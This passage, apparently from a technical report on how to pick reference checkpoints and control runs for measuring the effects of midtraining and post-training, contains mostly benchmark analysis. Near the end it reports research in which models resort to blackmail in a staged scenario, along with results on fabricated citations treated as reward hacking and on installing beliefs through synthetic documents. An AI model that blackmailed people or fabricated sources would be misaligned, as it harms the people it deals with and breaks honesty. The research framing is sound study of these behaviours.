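Base was trained on some instruction data, although Arcee AI lists "Instruction data: None" for it. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the data mix used to extend its context length included instruction-style data, such as Flan, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. This doesn't affect TrueBase, which the developers saved before the extension.

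### How much synthetic text TrueBase has seen

TrueBase may still have trained on a lot of text written by language models. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web pages, about 1 trillion of multilingual text and about 0.8 trillion of code. One of the rephrasing methods turns web pages into question-and-answer pairs, a format researchers often associate with post-training.

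Sirovatka and colleagues describe a 20-trillion-token mix in three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew 17 trillion in the same proportions. They don't break the 17 trillion down by phase, but those proportions would make the first phase about 11 trillion tokens long. Arcee AI's announcement instead gives phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion. Under either breakdown, TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens all come from the first phase.

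If all the synthetic text went into the mix, at least 1 trillion tokens of it must have been in the first phase, because the second and third phases together had room for only 7 trillion. TrueBase would have seen about 0.8 trillion of those, which is a rough lower limit. If the synthetic text was spread evenly, it made up about 40% of every phase, and TrueBase saw about 4 trillion tokens of it. The 4 trillion figure is only an illustration, since the developers may well have put more synthetic text in the later phases.

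TrueBase, which Arcee AI presents as the place to find out what a model learns "from the data alone", was trained on data that already included a good deal of model-written text. The checkpoint comes from before annealing and, by Arcee AI's account, before instruction data, but after the model had trained on question-and-answer text.

### Trinity Mini's checkpoint comes from a later phase

Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal* reports that the pre-anneal checkpoint of the smaller Trinity Mini, which has 26 billion parameters, was saved at learning rates of 0.0002 for Adam and 0.001 for Muon. Training used these two optimisers (rules that turn estimated directions into changes of the weights) for different parts of the network. Both rates match the peak rates that Sirovatka and colleagues list. TrueBase was also saved at its peak rates, 0.0002 for Adam and 0.0008 for Muon.

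The two checkpoints differ more in their training data. Trinity Mini's data came in phases of 7, 1.8 and 1.2 trillion tokens, and its pre-anneal checkpoint had trained on 8.8 trillion. That equals the first two phases combined, so the checkpoint seems to come from the end of the second phase, after the data first shifted towards mathematics and code. Arcee AI confirms that the checkpoint had already trained on significant amounts of both. A study of the two models' pre-anneal checkpoints would therefore compare one from before the data began to shift with one from after.

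### When to use one

A pre-anneal checkpoint is most useful for ruling out sources of a behaviour. If TrueBase already shows the behaviour, it can't have originated in the later data phases or in this model's instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. If the behaviour is missing from TrueBase but present in Preview, the evidence that post-training created it is much weaker, because it could also have come from the 7 trillion tokens in between, or from a skill that was already there but that jitter made unreliable. Testing Base as well narrows down these possibilities.

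A pre-anneal checkpoint will usually overstate the effect of post-training. In the scores that Chang and colleagues give for OLMo 2 7B, for example, the gain measured from the end of main pretraining is more than three times the gain measured from the released base model. The overstatement is largest where the late pretraining data target the skill being tested, as with mathematics in Trinity Large. It is smaller where post-training accounts for most of the gain, which may be the case for GPQA Diamond.

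Settling also moves the weights without teaching the model anything, so comparing the weights directly will turn up some false differences.

If only a pre-anneal checkpoint is available, annealing it on more of its original data, or averaging it with its neighbours, would remove part of the bias. For Trinity Large, however, Arcee AI published only one checkpoint at the high learning rate, so there are no neighbours to average, and few research groups can afford to anneal a 400-billion-parameter model.

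## Using the intermediate checkpoints of open training runs

Fully open training runs come with published data, code and a series of checkpoints, so a researcher can choose which checkpoint to use as the reference, look up what the model had trained on by then, and average or anneal the checkpoint if necessary. Only a handful of such runs exist, and their largest models have about 70 billion parameters, so findings from them may not carry over to much bigger models.

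### What developers have released

| Run | Base-model stages with separate checkpoints | Data public? |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B, 32B) | Main pretraining, midtraining | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) | Main pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension | Yes |
| Marin 8B | Phoenix, Starling, Deeper Starling | Yes |
| Marin 32B | Phase 3, Mantis | Yes |
| Apertus (8B, 70B) | Phases 3, 4 and 5 | Yes |
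| K2-V2 (70B) | Pretraining, Stages 1 to 4 | Classed as fully open |
| OlmPool (26 models of about 7B) | Before and after long-context extension | For the extension |

Ai2 publishes OLMo 2's pretraining, midtraining and post-training data along with intermediate checkpoints, according to its project page, *OLMo 2*. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 and the exact tokens used in each stage of base-model training. They also released smaller samples of the data, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining, which should make it easier to anneal an early checkpoint on data similar to what it was trained on.

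The rows for Marin (Stanford), Apertus (a Swiss project) and K2-V2 (LLM360) rely on Ettinger and colleagues, who class all three as fully open and scored them at several stages. They also class the Gaperon family as fully open but give only its final scores.

Checkpoints often have a step number, which is worth converting into tokens. Olmo 3 32B trained on about 8 million tokens per step, so the last main-pretraining steps in Chang and colleagues' two lists of scores are over 600 billion tokens apart. That is more than a tenth of main pretraining, so a study that used the earlier checkpoint as "the end of main pretraining" would have a baseline from well before the end.

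### Scores after each stage

Ettinger and colleagues tested both Olmo 3 models after every base stage. The mathematics score averages three tests, one of them GSM8K.

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, main pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| 7B, midtraining | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
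| 7B, extension (released base) | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 |
| 32B, main pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| 32B, midtraining, run 1 | 66.8 | 38.4 | 74.6 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| 32B, midtraining, run 2 | 65.4 | 39.3 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 78.9 |
| 32B, average of the two runs | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 | 79.4 |
| 32B, extension (released base) | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 |

Midtraining more than doubled the 7B model's mathematics score, using less than 2% of the model's training tokens. Part of that gain is probably specific to the tests, because for one of the midtraining datasets, the developers generated 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems that accompany MATH, one of the three tests.

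The long-context extension then reversed some of the gain. Mathematics fell by 5.4 points in the 7B model and 8.3 points in the 32B, while no other score fell by more than 1.3. If post-training brings the 32B model's mathematics score to x, the gain is x − 61.4 measured from the released base model but x − 69.7 measured from the end of midtraining. Here the later reference makes post-training look better, because some of the apparent gain may be recovery of skill the model had before the extension.

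The other open runs also improved a lot before post-training. These are their mathematics scores on the same tests:

| Run | Earliest stage scored | Last base stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7 | 41.7 | +29.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 33.2 | 53.9 | +20.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.5 | 54.4 | +30.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 48.4 | 61.4 | +13.0 |
| Marin 8B | 11.2 | 39.4 | +28.2 |
| Marin 32B | 25.8 | 49.3 | +23.5 |
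| Apertus 8B | 19.2 | 29.3 | +10.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 34.2 | 40.6 | +6.4 |
| K2-V2 70B | 46.1 | 72.8 | +26.7 |

The length of the late stages doesn't explain the size of the gain. Apertus gained 6 to 10 points over its last 3 trillion tokens, a fifth of the run, which covered two phases with a falling learning rate. Olmo 3 7B gained 31 points over 150 billion tokens.

K2-V2 has the most stages, so researchers can use it to find most precisely when a change appeared. Its mathematics score rose by 14.0 points in the first stage after pretraining, 0.8 in the second, 8.6 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. A researcher who finds a new behaviour in the finished model could test the five base checkpoints in turn and then read the data for the stage where the behaviour first appears.

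### An average of two runs

The 32B midtrained checkpoint needs more care than the others because it is the average of two midtraining runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training). It therefore has no immediately preceding checkpoint, and nobody can follow a behaviour continuously from main pretraining to the published midtrained model.

Averaging also raised the scores. In mathematics, the averaged model beat the first run by 2.9 points and the second by 4.3. (The report's text gives the second gain as 1.6, which doesn't match its table of scores.) That puts the averaged model 3.6 points above the mean score of the two runs. The total gain since the end of main pretraining was 21.3 points, so about a sixth of what looks like the effect of midtraining comes from averaging.

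The gap between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much chance alone can change a result. They differ by 1.4 points in mathematics, 0.9 in code and not at all in question answering. A one-point gap in mathematics between two of these checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference. Two runs are too few to estimate the spread well, though, and on one set of mathematics problems the gap was 2.4 points.

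The Olmo 3 7B midtrained checkpoint comes from a single run, because early experiments at that size showed no similar benefit from averaging. The OLMo 2 7B base model is an average of three runs, and the 32B is an average of four.

Token counts for averaged models can also be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues give 5.7 trillion tokens for the averaged 32B checkpoint. That total counts both midtraining runs, but neither of the models being averaged trained on more than 5.6 trillion. They give 6.2 trillion for the released base model, which doesn't match any sum of the stages they describe.

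### The extension as a stage of its own

Long-context extension is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model's label in a way users would notice. In Olmo 3 it raised the longest input from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Olmo 3's released base model comes after this stage, while OLMo 2 had no such stage, so its released base model comes from the end of midtraining. Apertus added long documents to the data of its last phase, and no checkpoint separates their effect from that of the rest of the phase. Marin 32B had not been through an extension when Ettinger and colleagues tested it.

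To study the extension itself, researchers can use OlmPool, a set of matched checkpoints from before and after the extension that Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues released in *Cracks in the Foundation*. They pretrained each model on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then extended it with 10 billion more. The models differ only in a few architectural details, such as how much of the preceding text some layers can use.

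The models were hard to tell apart before the extension, but afterwards their scores on HELMET, a test of work with long documents, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Scores on ordinary benchmarks before the extension explained only about 17% of the variation, and scores on a shorter version of HELMET explained 32%. One model's pre-extension checkpoint is therefore a poor substitute for another model's missing one, even when the two score alike on everything they can already do.

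The pairs don't isolate the effect of long documents, however. Bertsch and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero during the extension, so the second checkpoint also benefits from annealing. They took the data from Olmo 3's extension mix, and if they kept its published proportions, each model also trained on roughly a billion tokens of instructions and reasoning traces.

### Studies that start from the released base model

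Researchers who follow a behaviour through post-training often treat the released base model as stage zero. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven model families, using 21 checkpoints in total. Each family supplied the base model, the model after SFT and a later one after preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Copies of each checkpoint played 200-round games in which the group does better when enough players cooperate than when none do, but a player can often gain by leaving cooperation to others. The players could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

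Averaged over six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 at the last stage. The decline is 9.8 points larger at the last stage than in the base models, and 6.9 of those points are present after SFT. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the effect, mostly during SFT.

That first step is also the one that depends on what the base model has already seen, and the base models of the seven families haven't all seen the same kinds of data. Olmo 3 7B's base model had trained on instructions and reasoning traces. Nobody outside the company can check whether Mistral 7B's had. Five of the base models cooperated more when they could see more rounds, while cooperation fell by 7.6 points for InternLM2's and 6.0 for Qwen 3's, close to the average drop after SFT. We can't tell whether pretraining data caused this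 difference. For Olmo 3, testing this would take little compute, because the same games can be run on the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining.

Naboulsi (2026) used the same kind of scale in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, preregistering the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Twelve checkpoints from three series answered 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Two series start from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the third from OLMo 2 13B. In each series, stage 0 is the released base model, stage 1 is the checkpoint after SFT, stage 2 is the checkpoint after preference tuning, and stage 3 is the finished model.

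On questions about real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% at stage 0 to 56.7% at stage 3. In the statistical model, each stage multiplies the odds of fabrication by 2.41, but this figure averages one large step with two small ones. The observed rates rise steeply from the base model to SFT and then flatten. As in the cooperation games, most of the change happens in the first step after the reference checkpoint.

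The low starting value also needs interpreting, because only 5.3% of the answers from OLMo 2 13B's base model contained any citation, against 76.3% for the finished model. As Naboulsi points out, base models fabricate little partly because they don't do what the prompt asks. An earlier checkpoint that has trained on no instruction data is a better reference for tracing where a behaviour came from, but it may follow the prompt even less well, and its score may then mean little.

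The direction of an effect can even differ between base models. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication in the three original base models fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, but it rose in the base model of Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later. Of the original three, only the OLMo 2 series has public data and intermediate checkpoints that would let an outsider add a stage before the base model.

### Finding the right parent

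Even the released base model can be hard to identify. InternLM2 7B has two candidates, *internlm2-base-7b* and *internlm2-7b*. Liu and colleagues chose the first, despite its less obvious name, because the documentation for the SFT model names InternLM2-Base as its parent. The second had additional pretraining that the SFT model never received, so comparing the chat model with it would count the effect of that pretraining, with its sign reversed, as part of the post-training change.

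They could not get an exact match for SmolLM2 1.7B. The documentation for its SFT model lists a parent model with an 8,000-token context, but they tested the published 1.7B base model. For that family, the first step may therefore include some change from before SFT.

Stage labels mean different things in different projects. "Stage 1" is main pretraining in Olmo 3 but the first stage after main pretraining in K2-V2. A checkpoint's files can also change while its name stays the same. For one of their comparisons, Ettinger and colleagues used an updated K2-V2 checkpoint uploaded in January 2026, so someone who downloaded the model in 2025 may have a different reference. Naboulsi guarded against this by recording the exact revision of each checkpoint.

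### When there is no base model

Developers sometimes release only the finished model. Qwen 3 32B, which researchers often use as a standard of comparison for open reasoning models, has no released base model. Qwen 3 8B does have one, and Liu and colleagues used it, but comparing the 32B model with the 8B base would mix the effect of post-training with that of size.

Phi-4, from Microsoft, seems to be in the same position. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know population statistics, such as how common diabetes is at a given age. It names seven open-weight models but counts twelve, which fits if five came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version and two, probably Phi-4 and a distilled DeepSeek R1, in only one. If that reading is right, the paper's finding that instruction tuning made little consistent difference rests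 on the five models with both versions and leaves Phi-4 out.

A different fallback is an older model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the style of the continuations with that of the human writers. Their most important base model was OpenAI's davinci-002. They argue that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on text written by other language models, and that davinci-002 is relatively "clean". They compare it to steel made before atomic testing, which is free of later contamination.

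Davinci-002 is a reasonable choice for their question of how far today's models have drifted from human style, but it would be a poor reference for measuring post-training. It differs from a recent model in its pretraining data and probably in its architecture and size, and the measured difference would include the effects of all of these. OpenAI hasn't published the pretraining data, so the main reason to think it is clean is its age. Anyone planning to use the model should also check that OpenAI still offers access.

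Milička and colleagues also included GPT-3.5-turbo in its completion mode, which continues a text without needing a system prompt. They note that it isn't a true base model, because OpenAI had already trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. So the way a model accepts input isn't evidence of which training stage it comes from.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, is a better older reference for Olmo 3. It uses the same tokenizer, and its data are public, including a midtraining pool with no long reasoning traces listed. But the two generations already differed widely at the end of main pretraining, when their 7B models scored 12.7 and 23.5 in mathematics. Comparing the released base models would therefore attribute to midtraining a difference that partly arose before it.

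## Building a reference with a control run

OLMo 2 differs from Olmo 3 in too many ways to stand in for an Olmo 3 that never trained on reasoning traces. When no saved checkpoint lacks only the ingredient under study, researchers can produce one with a control run. They start from the checkpoint where the real run introduced the ingredient and train for the same number of tokens on the same learning-rate schedule, but leave the ingredient out.

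Let P be the end of main pretraining, as before, T the checkpoint that midtraining with the ingredient produces, and C the checkpoint that the control run produces. Then

m(T) − m(P) = [m(C) − m(P)] + [m(T) − m(C)].

The first bracket is the gain that more training and a falling learning rate would have brought anyway. The second is the effect of the ingredient. A study that uses a pre-anneal checkpoint as its reference measures the sum of the two, while one that compares against a control run measures only the second.

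The control checkpoint, C, can also serve as the "before" model in a study of post-training. If the study is about assistant-like behaviour, the difference between the finished model and C includes the effect of instruction data from both midtraining and post-training. It excludes the benefit of annealing, because C was annealed too.

When an ingredient is removed, other data must replace it to keep the token counts equal. The replacement is usually web text, so the second bracket measures the ingredient's effect relative to web text. Ettinger and colleagues found that a crawl of scientific and educational sites beat their ordinary web text by about 2 points in mathematics and on both groups of multiple-choice tests. A control run that used that crawl as the replacement would make other ingredients look about 2 points weaker.

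### Microanneals and their baselines

Olmo 3 tested candidate datasets for midtraining with small runs called microanneals, because there were too many candidates (dozens) to give each one a 100-billion-token run. The standard microanneal mixes 5 billion tokens of the dataset under test with 5 billion tokens of web text and anneals a pretrained checkpoint on the mixture. The control anneals on 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

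Some datasets were too small for this, so the developers halved the recipe. They did this for two new sets of reasoning data, one targeting habits such as backtracking and the other built from problems whose answers a program can check:

| Test | Web text only | With reasoning data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 19.5 | +11.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 18.4 | 26.8 | +8.4 |
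| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.3 | 13.6 | +7.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 6.2 | 12.6 | +6.4 |
| Basic skills | 80.9 | 82.9 | +2.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 77.6 | 77.7 | +0.1 |
| Written question answering | 53.7 | 52.9 | −0.8 |
| MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | −1.5 |

Both models annealed for the same number of tokens, so annealing can't explain the gains in mathematics and programming.

The same report gives the gains from its mathematics datasets relative to the checkpoint before the microanneal. The mathematics data from OLMo 2 raised GSM8K by 38.2 points, and a set of mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model raised it by 27.4. These figures aren't comparable with the 8.4 points in the table, because they correspond to the sum of the two brackets and 8.4 corresponds to the second bracket alone. To convert between them, we would need to know how much GSM8K improved in a web-only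 run from the same checkpoint, which the report doesn't give.

That missing number could be close to zero, since lowering the learning rate did nothing for OLMo 2's GSM8K score, or it could be several points. The web-only control for the reasoning data scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 7.9 on HumanEval, while a web-only control for another dataset, trained on the full 10 billion tokens, scored 22.4 and 16.0. The extra length may not fully explain the difference, because the two controls may have started from different checkpoints. Measured against the longer control, though, the reasoning data's HumanEval gain would have been 3.5 points instead of 11.6. The gap between 38.2 and 8.4 is wide enough that the mathematics data probably helped GSM8K more, but it is not enough to conclude that they helped four and a half times as much.

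Ettinger and colleagues sometimes left out the matched control when they had many datasets of different sizes to compare. One web-only run can serve every microanneal of the same length, but each new length needs its own. For mathematics alone they ran 80 microanneals on 25 data sources. At the standard length, these would have used 800 billion tokens, eight times as many as the midtraining run they were preparing for. The control isn't needed to rank datasets tested at the same length, because subtracting its score would shift every result by the same amount.

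The report also uses a third baseline, a microanneal on mathematics and code. Compared with this stronger control, the backtracking data raised Minerva and HumanEval by about 14 points each and MBPP by 20. These gains are larger than the ones in the table, even though we might expect a stronger control to leave less room for improvement. The runs may have differed in length or in the amount of reasoning data, but the report doesn't give enough detail to tell. A gain from a microanneal therefore means little without the baseline and the amount of data.

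### The same comparison at full length

Olmo 3's instruction data and reasoning traces also got a control at the full 100 billion tokens, in the with-and-without test described earlier. These are the results for each group of tests:

| Tests | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 | +5.6 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 | +2.7 |
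| Other multiple choice | 74.0 | 75.7 | +1.7 |
| Question answering | 66.7 | 68.1 | +1.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 63.6 | 64.9 | +1.3 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 | +1.1 |

These scores aren't directly comparable to those of the released Olmo 3 models, because the developers tested their mixes on earlier checkpoints, before main pretraining had finished.

The comparison was also made before the developers removed benchmark questions from the data. Flan, which supplies most of the instruction data in the final mix, was one of the most contaminated sources, with whole test or validation sets copied into its templates. Some of the gain in question answering may therefore come from leaked answers. The developers later ran a control for this too, annealing for 100 billion tokens on the same mix with and without the contaminated documents. With those documents, scores were substantially higher on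 Minerva and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD, but lower on GSM8K. Cleaning also removed the benchmarks' training examples, so part of the difference may come from less practice on similar questions.

The with-and-without comparison uses two base models, and a gain between base models may not last after SFT. Between the first and third versions of the midtraining mix, the average base-model score rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but after a quick round of SFT, the average on the post-training tests rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. Between the third and fifth versions, the gain carried over, with the base-model average rising by 2.4 points and the average after SFT by 2.0.

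### Crossing midtraining with post-training

To find out whether a gain lasts, researchers can give the control the same post-training as the real model. This makes a two-by-two design, with and without the midtraining data, before and after post-training. Suppose a test gives these scores (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
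| Control midtraining, web text only | 40 | x |
| Midtraining with instructions and traces | 55 | 65 |

A study without a post-trained control never learns x. It knows that post-training added 10 points to the midtrained model and that the midtraining data were worth 15 points beforehand. What follows from this depends entirely on the missing score:

| x | Gain from post-training, control | Gain from post-training, midtrained | Midtraining data's effect on the finished model | Interaction |
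|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +20 | +10 | +5 | −10 |
| 50 | +10 | +10 | +15 | 0 |
| 42 | +2 | +10 | +23 | +8 |

The interaction is the gain from post-training with the midtraining data minus the gain without it, (65 − 55) − (x − 40). If x is 60, post-training can add 20 points by itself, and a study that starts from the released base model would measure only half of that gain. If x is 42, post-training adds little unless the model has been midtrained first.

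The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale. Going from 50% to 75% accuracy halves the errors, as does going from 90% to 95%, but the first is a gain of 25 points and the second a gain of 5. Tests on which the midtrained model already scores close to the maximum will therefore tend to show a negative interaction in points, whatever the model learns in each stage.

### A control with its own post-training

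Outsiders who want to fill in all four cells can't repeat a developer's post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, while studying how to change what a model believes. A common method is to write thousands of documents that describe an invented fact or habit as real, and train the model on them. Ideally this training happens in midtraining, before post-training, but many researchers save time by training the finished model instead. The paper proposes grafting, which means training the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

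To judge grafting, they needed a model that had actually been midtrained on the documents and then post-trained. They started from the base model of Qwen3-14B. They couldn't repeat the official Qwen3-14B post-training on their midtrained model, so comparing it with the official post-trained model would have mixed the effect of midtraining with the effect of a different post-training recipe. Instead, they wrote a smaller recipe, with 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering, and applied it to both their midtrained model and a control.

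One model was midtrained on 13.63 million tokens of documents about a model that cares about animal welfare, plus the same amount of educational web text. The control kept the web text but replaced each animal-welfare document with another piece of educational text of the same length. Both models trained on 27.26 million tokens in 57,453 documents, so their training differed only in what half of those tokens were about.

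Nutter and colleagues admit that their control trained on twice as much educational text as the midtrained model, which may have made it more capable than the plain base model would have been after the same post-training. If so, the comparison would exaggerate any harm the documents did to the midtrained model's abilities. But on GSM8K the midtrained model did better, scoring 92% to the control's 82%, averaged over two seeds. Documents about animal welfare seem unlikely to teach arithmetic, so I'd guess that most of this 10-point gap is variation between runs.

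The homemade recipe also made the models less realistic. The control averaged 38 on a mix of knowledge, instruction-following and tool-use tests, while the official Qwen3-14B averaged about 81 on what seems to be the same mix. The recipe includes no reinforcement learning, and Nutter and colleagues say it is only a fraction of what a developer would use. An interaction with full-scale post-training could look very different.

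Another group's released checkpoints let them fill in a grid with more serious post-training. That group had midtrained a 120B Nemotron model on a half-and-half mix of general text and documents describing good values, alongside a control that got only the general text. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning. The test puts the model in a staged scenario where it can resort to blackmail, and the figures are the percentage of runs in which it did:

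| Midtraining | Before SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text only (control) | 19 | 37 | 45 |
| Half general text, half documents on values | 0 | 31.5 | 32.5 |

SFT raised the blackmail rate by 31.5 points in the model trained on the documents and by 18 points in the control. The other 13.5 points are the interaction, which here means that SFT undid most of the documents' effect. The documents lowered the rate by 19 points before SFT but by only 5.5 points afterwards. Without the control, SFT would seem to have caused the whole 31.5-point rise by teaching the model to blackmail.

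With 400 samples per model, the standard error of the 5.5-point gap is about 3.3 points, so the documents may have had no remaining effect after SFT. The 12.5-point gap after reinforcement learning is much clearer. Nutter and colleagues took the pre-SFT scores from the other group's paper and measured the later scores themselves, which adds some uncertainty to the interaction.

Liu and colleagues, whose definition of midtraining this report uses, ran a larger grid with smaller models, combining each of five midtraining mixes with each of four fine-tuning datasets. As a control, they continued training on ordinary web text for the same number of tokens. In the 1B model, midtraining on code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python by 0.286, but changed the loss after fine-tuning on GSM8K by only 0.015. Midtraining on mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K by 0.091 and did not change the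 loss on Python.

Liu and colleagues' mix with 5% Flan instructions changed the loss by at most 0.002 on any of the four datasets. Olmo 3's test of instructions and traces together showed a clear benefit, so perhaps most of it came from the traces, at least in mathematics. But Liu and colleagues used much smaller models and measured loss rather than test scores. Olmo 3's developers also found in their own microanneals that Flan helped with question answering.

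### How far apart two identical runs end up

A difference between a run and its control is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses this comparison as its control, repeating the same fine-tuning with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary when only the seed changes. This spread was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which only reflects the limited number of test questions.

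The best measurements of this spread for pretraining come from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025), which pretrained 1,050 models using 14 model sizes up to 1B parameters and 25 data recipes, with three seeds for each combination. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks.

If one run's score has a standard deviation of σ and scores vary independently, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and an interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 2σ. At σ = 2 points, that is 2.8 points for a simple comparison and 4 for an interaction. Three runs per cell would reduce these to 1.6 and 2.3. The 10-point interaction in the invented example would still stand out, but an interaction of 1 to 3 points, the size of most of Olmo 3's gains from instructions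 and traces, would not.

A control branched from a shared checkpoint should be less noisy than this. The seeds in *DataDecide* changed the initial weights and the order of all the data, whereas a midtraining run and its control share everything up to the end of main pretraining. The two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 32B, which differed only in their seeds, ended just over a point apart in mathematics. By that rough standard, the 5.6-point gain in mathematics from instructions and traces is real, and the 1.1-point gain in code could be chance. However, a branched control measures the effect on only one pretrained model, and another might respond differently.

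Even the sign of an effect can change with the seed. Nutter and colleagues compared grafting with direct training on the finished model, scoring from 0 to 100 how strongly each model showed the installed habit. For one habit they repeated both methods with three seeds. Grafting scored 4.8 points higher with one seed, 4.1 higher with another and 11.6 lower with the third. The 95% interval for the third difference was −18.2 to −4.9, so a study with only that seed would have found grafting significantly worse. Their main result varied much less. With every seed, grafting kept a wider gap than direct training between the model's belief in real things and in made-up ones, by 37 to 44 points.

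Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports post-training runs that shared a base model, a seed and the same division of work between processors, but ended with different weights. It also reports rebuilding some of the *DataDecide* pretraining runs from published scripts and reproducing the starting weights of the 150M and 1B models exactly. Researchers could therefore add control runs to that collection without retraining everything in it.

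### What a control costs

Many pretraining studies use one seed because repeated runs are expensive. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on distributed pretraining, gives this reason for its single-seed results and cites several other papers that do the same. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used three seeds for every cell of a two-by-two grid, which it ran for each of three data selection methods. This took 36 training runs from scratch.

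Olmo 3's published timings allow a rough cost estimate for a 32B model. Each midtraining run took at most a day and a half on 512 GPUs, which costs about $37,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The whole model cost $2.75 million at the same rate, so a midtraining control adds little more than 1%.

Post-training the control is the expensive part. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, or up to $440,000 if it kept all 1,024 GPUs busy, though that includes repeated runs to tune the settings. With three seeds for both the real mix and the control, a full two-by-two design could cost about as much as the model itself. Because a model like ZAYA1-8B trained on reasoning traces from the first phase onwards, its control has to repeat pretraining from the beginning. Repeating just the main pretraining of Olmo 3 32B would cost about $1.95 million.

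### Whether small controls predict large ones

Most researchers will have to run their controls on small models or for short stretches of training. In *DataDecide*, ranking data recipes by their performance at 150M parameters identified the better of two recipes at 1B about 80% of the time. None of eight methods that extrapolate from several small sizes did better for the same amount of computation. Rankings on ARC Easy were reliable even with very small models, those on HellaSwag needed much more computation, and SocialIQA was hard to predict at any size.

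These results are encouraging for choosing a dataset but less so for building a reference. They show how often a small experiment picks the better dataset, but building a reference also requires knowing the size of the effect. Magnusson and colleagues also stopped at 1B parameters and compared pretraining corpora, so we don't yet know whether small controls predict the effect of midtraining data in a 32B model.

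Short runs also use a different data mixture from long ones. A standard microanneal gives the dataset under test half of all tokens, whereas the two new reasoning datasets together make up about 1% of Olmo 3's final midtraining mix. In the microanneal, those datasets lowered MMLU by 1.5 points, but when the developers added all their traces and instruction data in a full-length run, scores on both groups of multiple-choice tests improved. The instruction data may have made up for the loss, or the loss may only appear when reasoning data take up much of the mix. Distinguishing these explanations would take another 100-billion-token run, with the traces but without the instruction data.

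## Effects on comparisons of features and weights

Two checkpoints can get the same test score in different ways, so some researchers compare their internals instead. Model diffing compares either the weights or the activations, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a text.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

One layer of a model has a few thousand activations but represents far more concepts, so individual activations are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, which approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in activation space and, when the method works, stands for one recognisable concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two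 or more models at once.

For a text x, the crosscoder computes one strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j and uses it for both models. It then rebuilds each model's activations h from that model's own set of vectors, called decoder vectors:

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_base,ⱼ + b_base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) d_chat,ⱼ + b_chat

where each b is a constant. Training minimises the error in both approximations plus a penalty, Σⱼ fⱼ(x)(‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖), which keeps the number of active features small. Because the strength is the same for both models, the length of each decoder vector, ‖d‖, shows how much the feature contributes in that model. If the base model doesn't use a feature, its vector can shrink to zero.

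The relative decoder norm turns the two lengths into a single number. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat,ⱼ‖ − ‖d_base,ⱼ‖) / max(‖d_chat,ⱼ‖, ‖d_base,ⱼ‖)].

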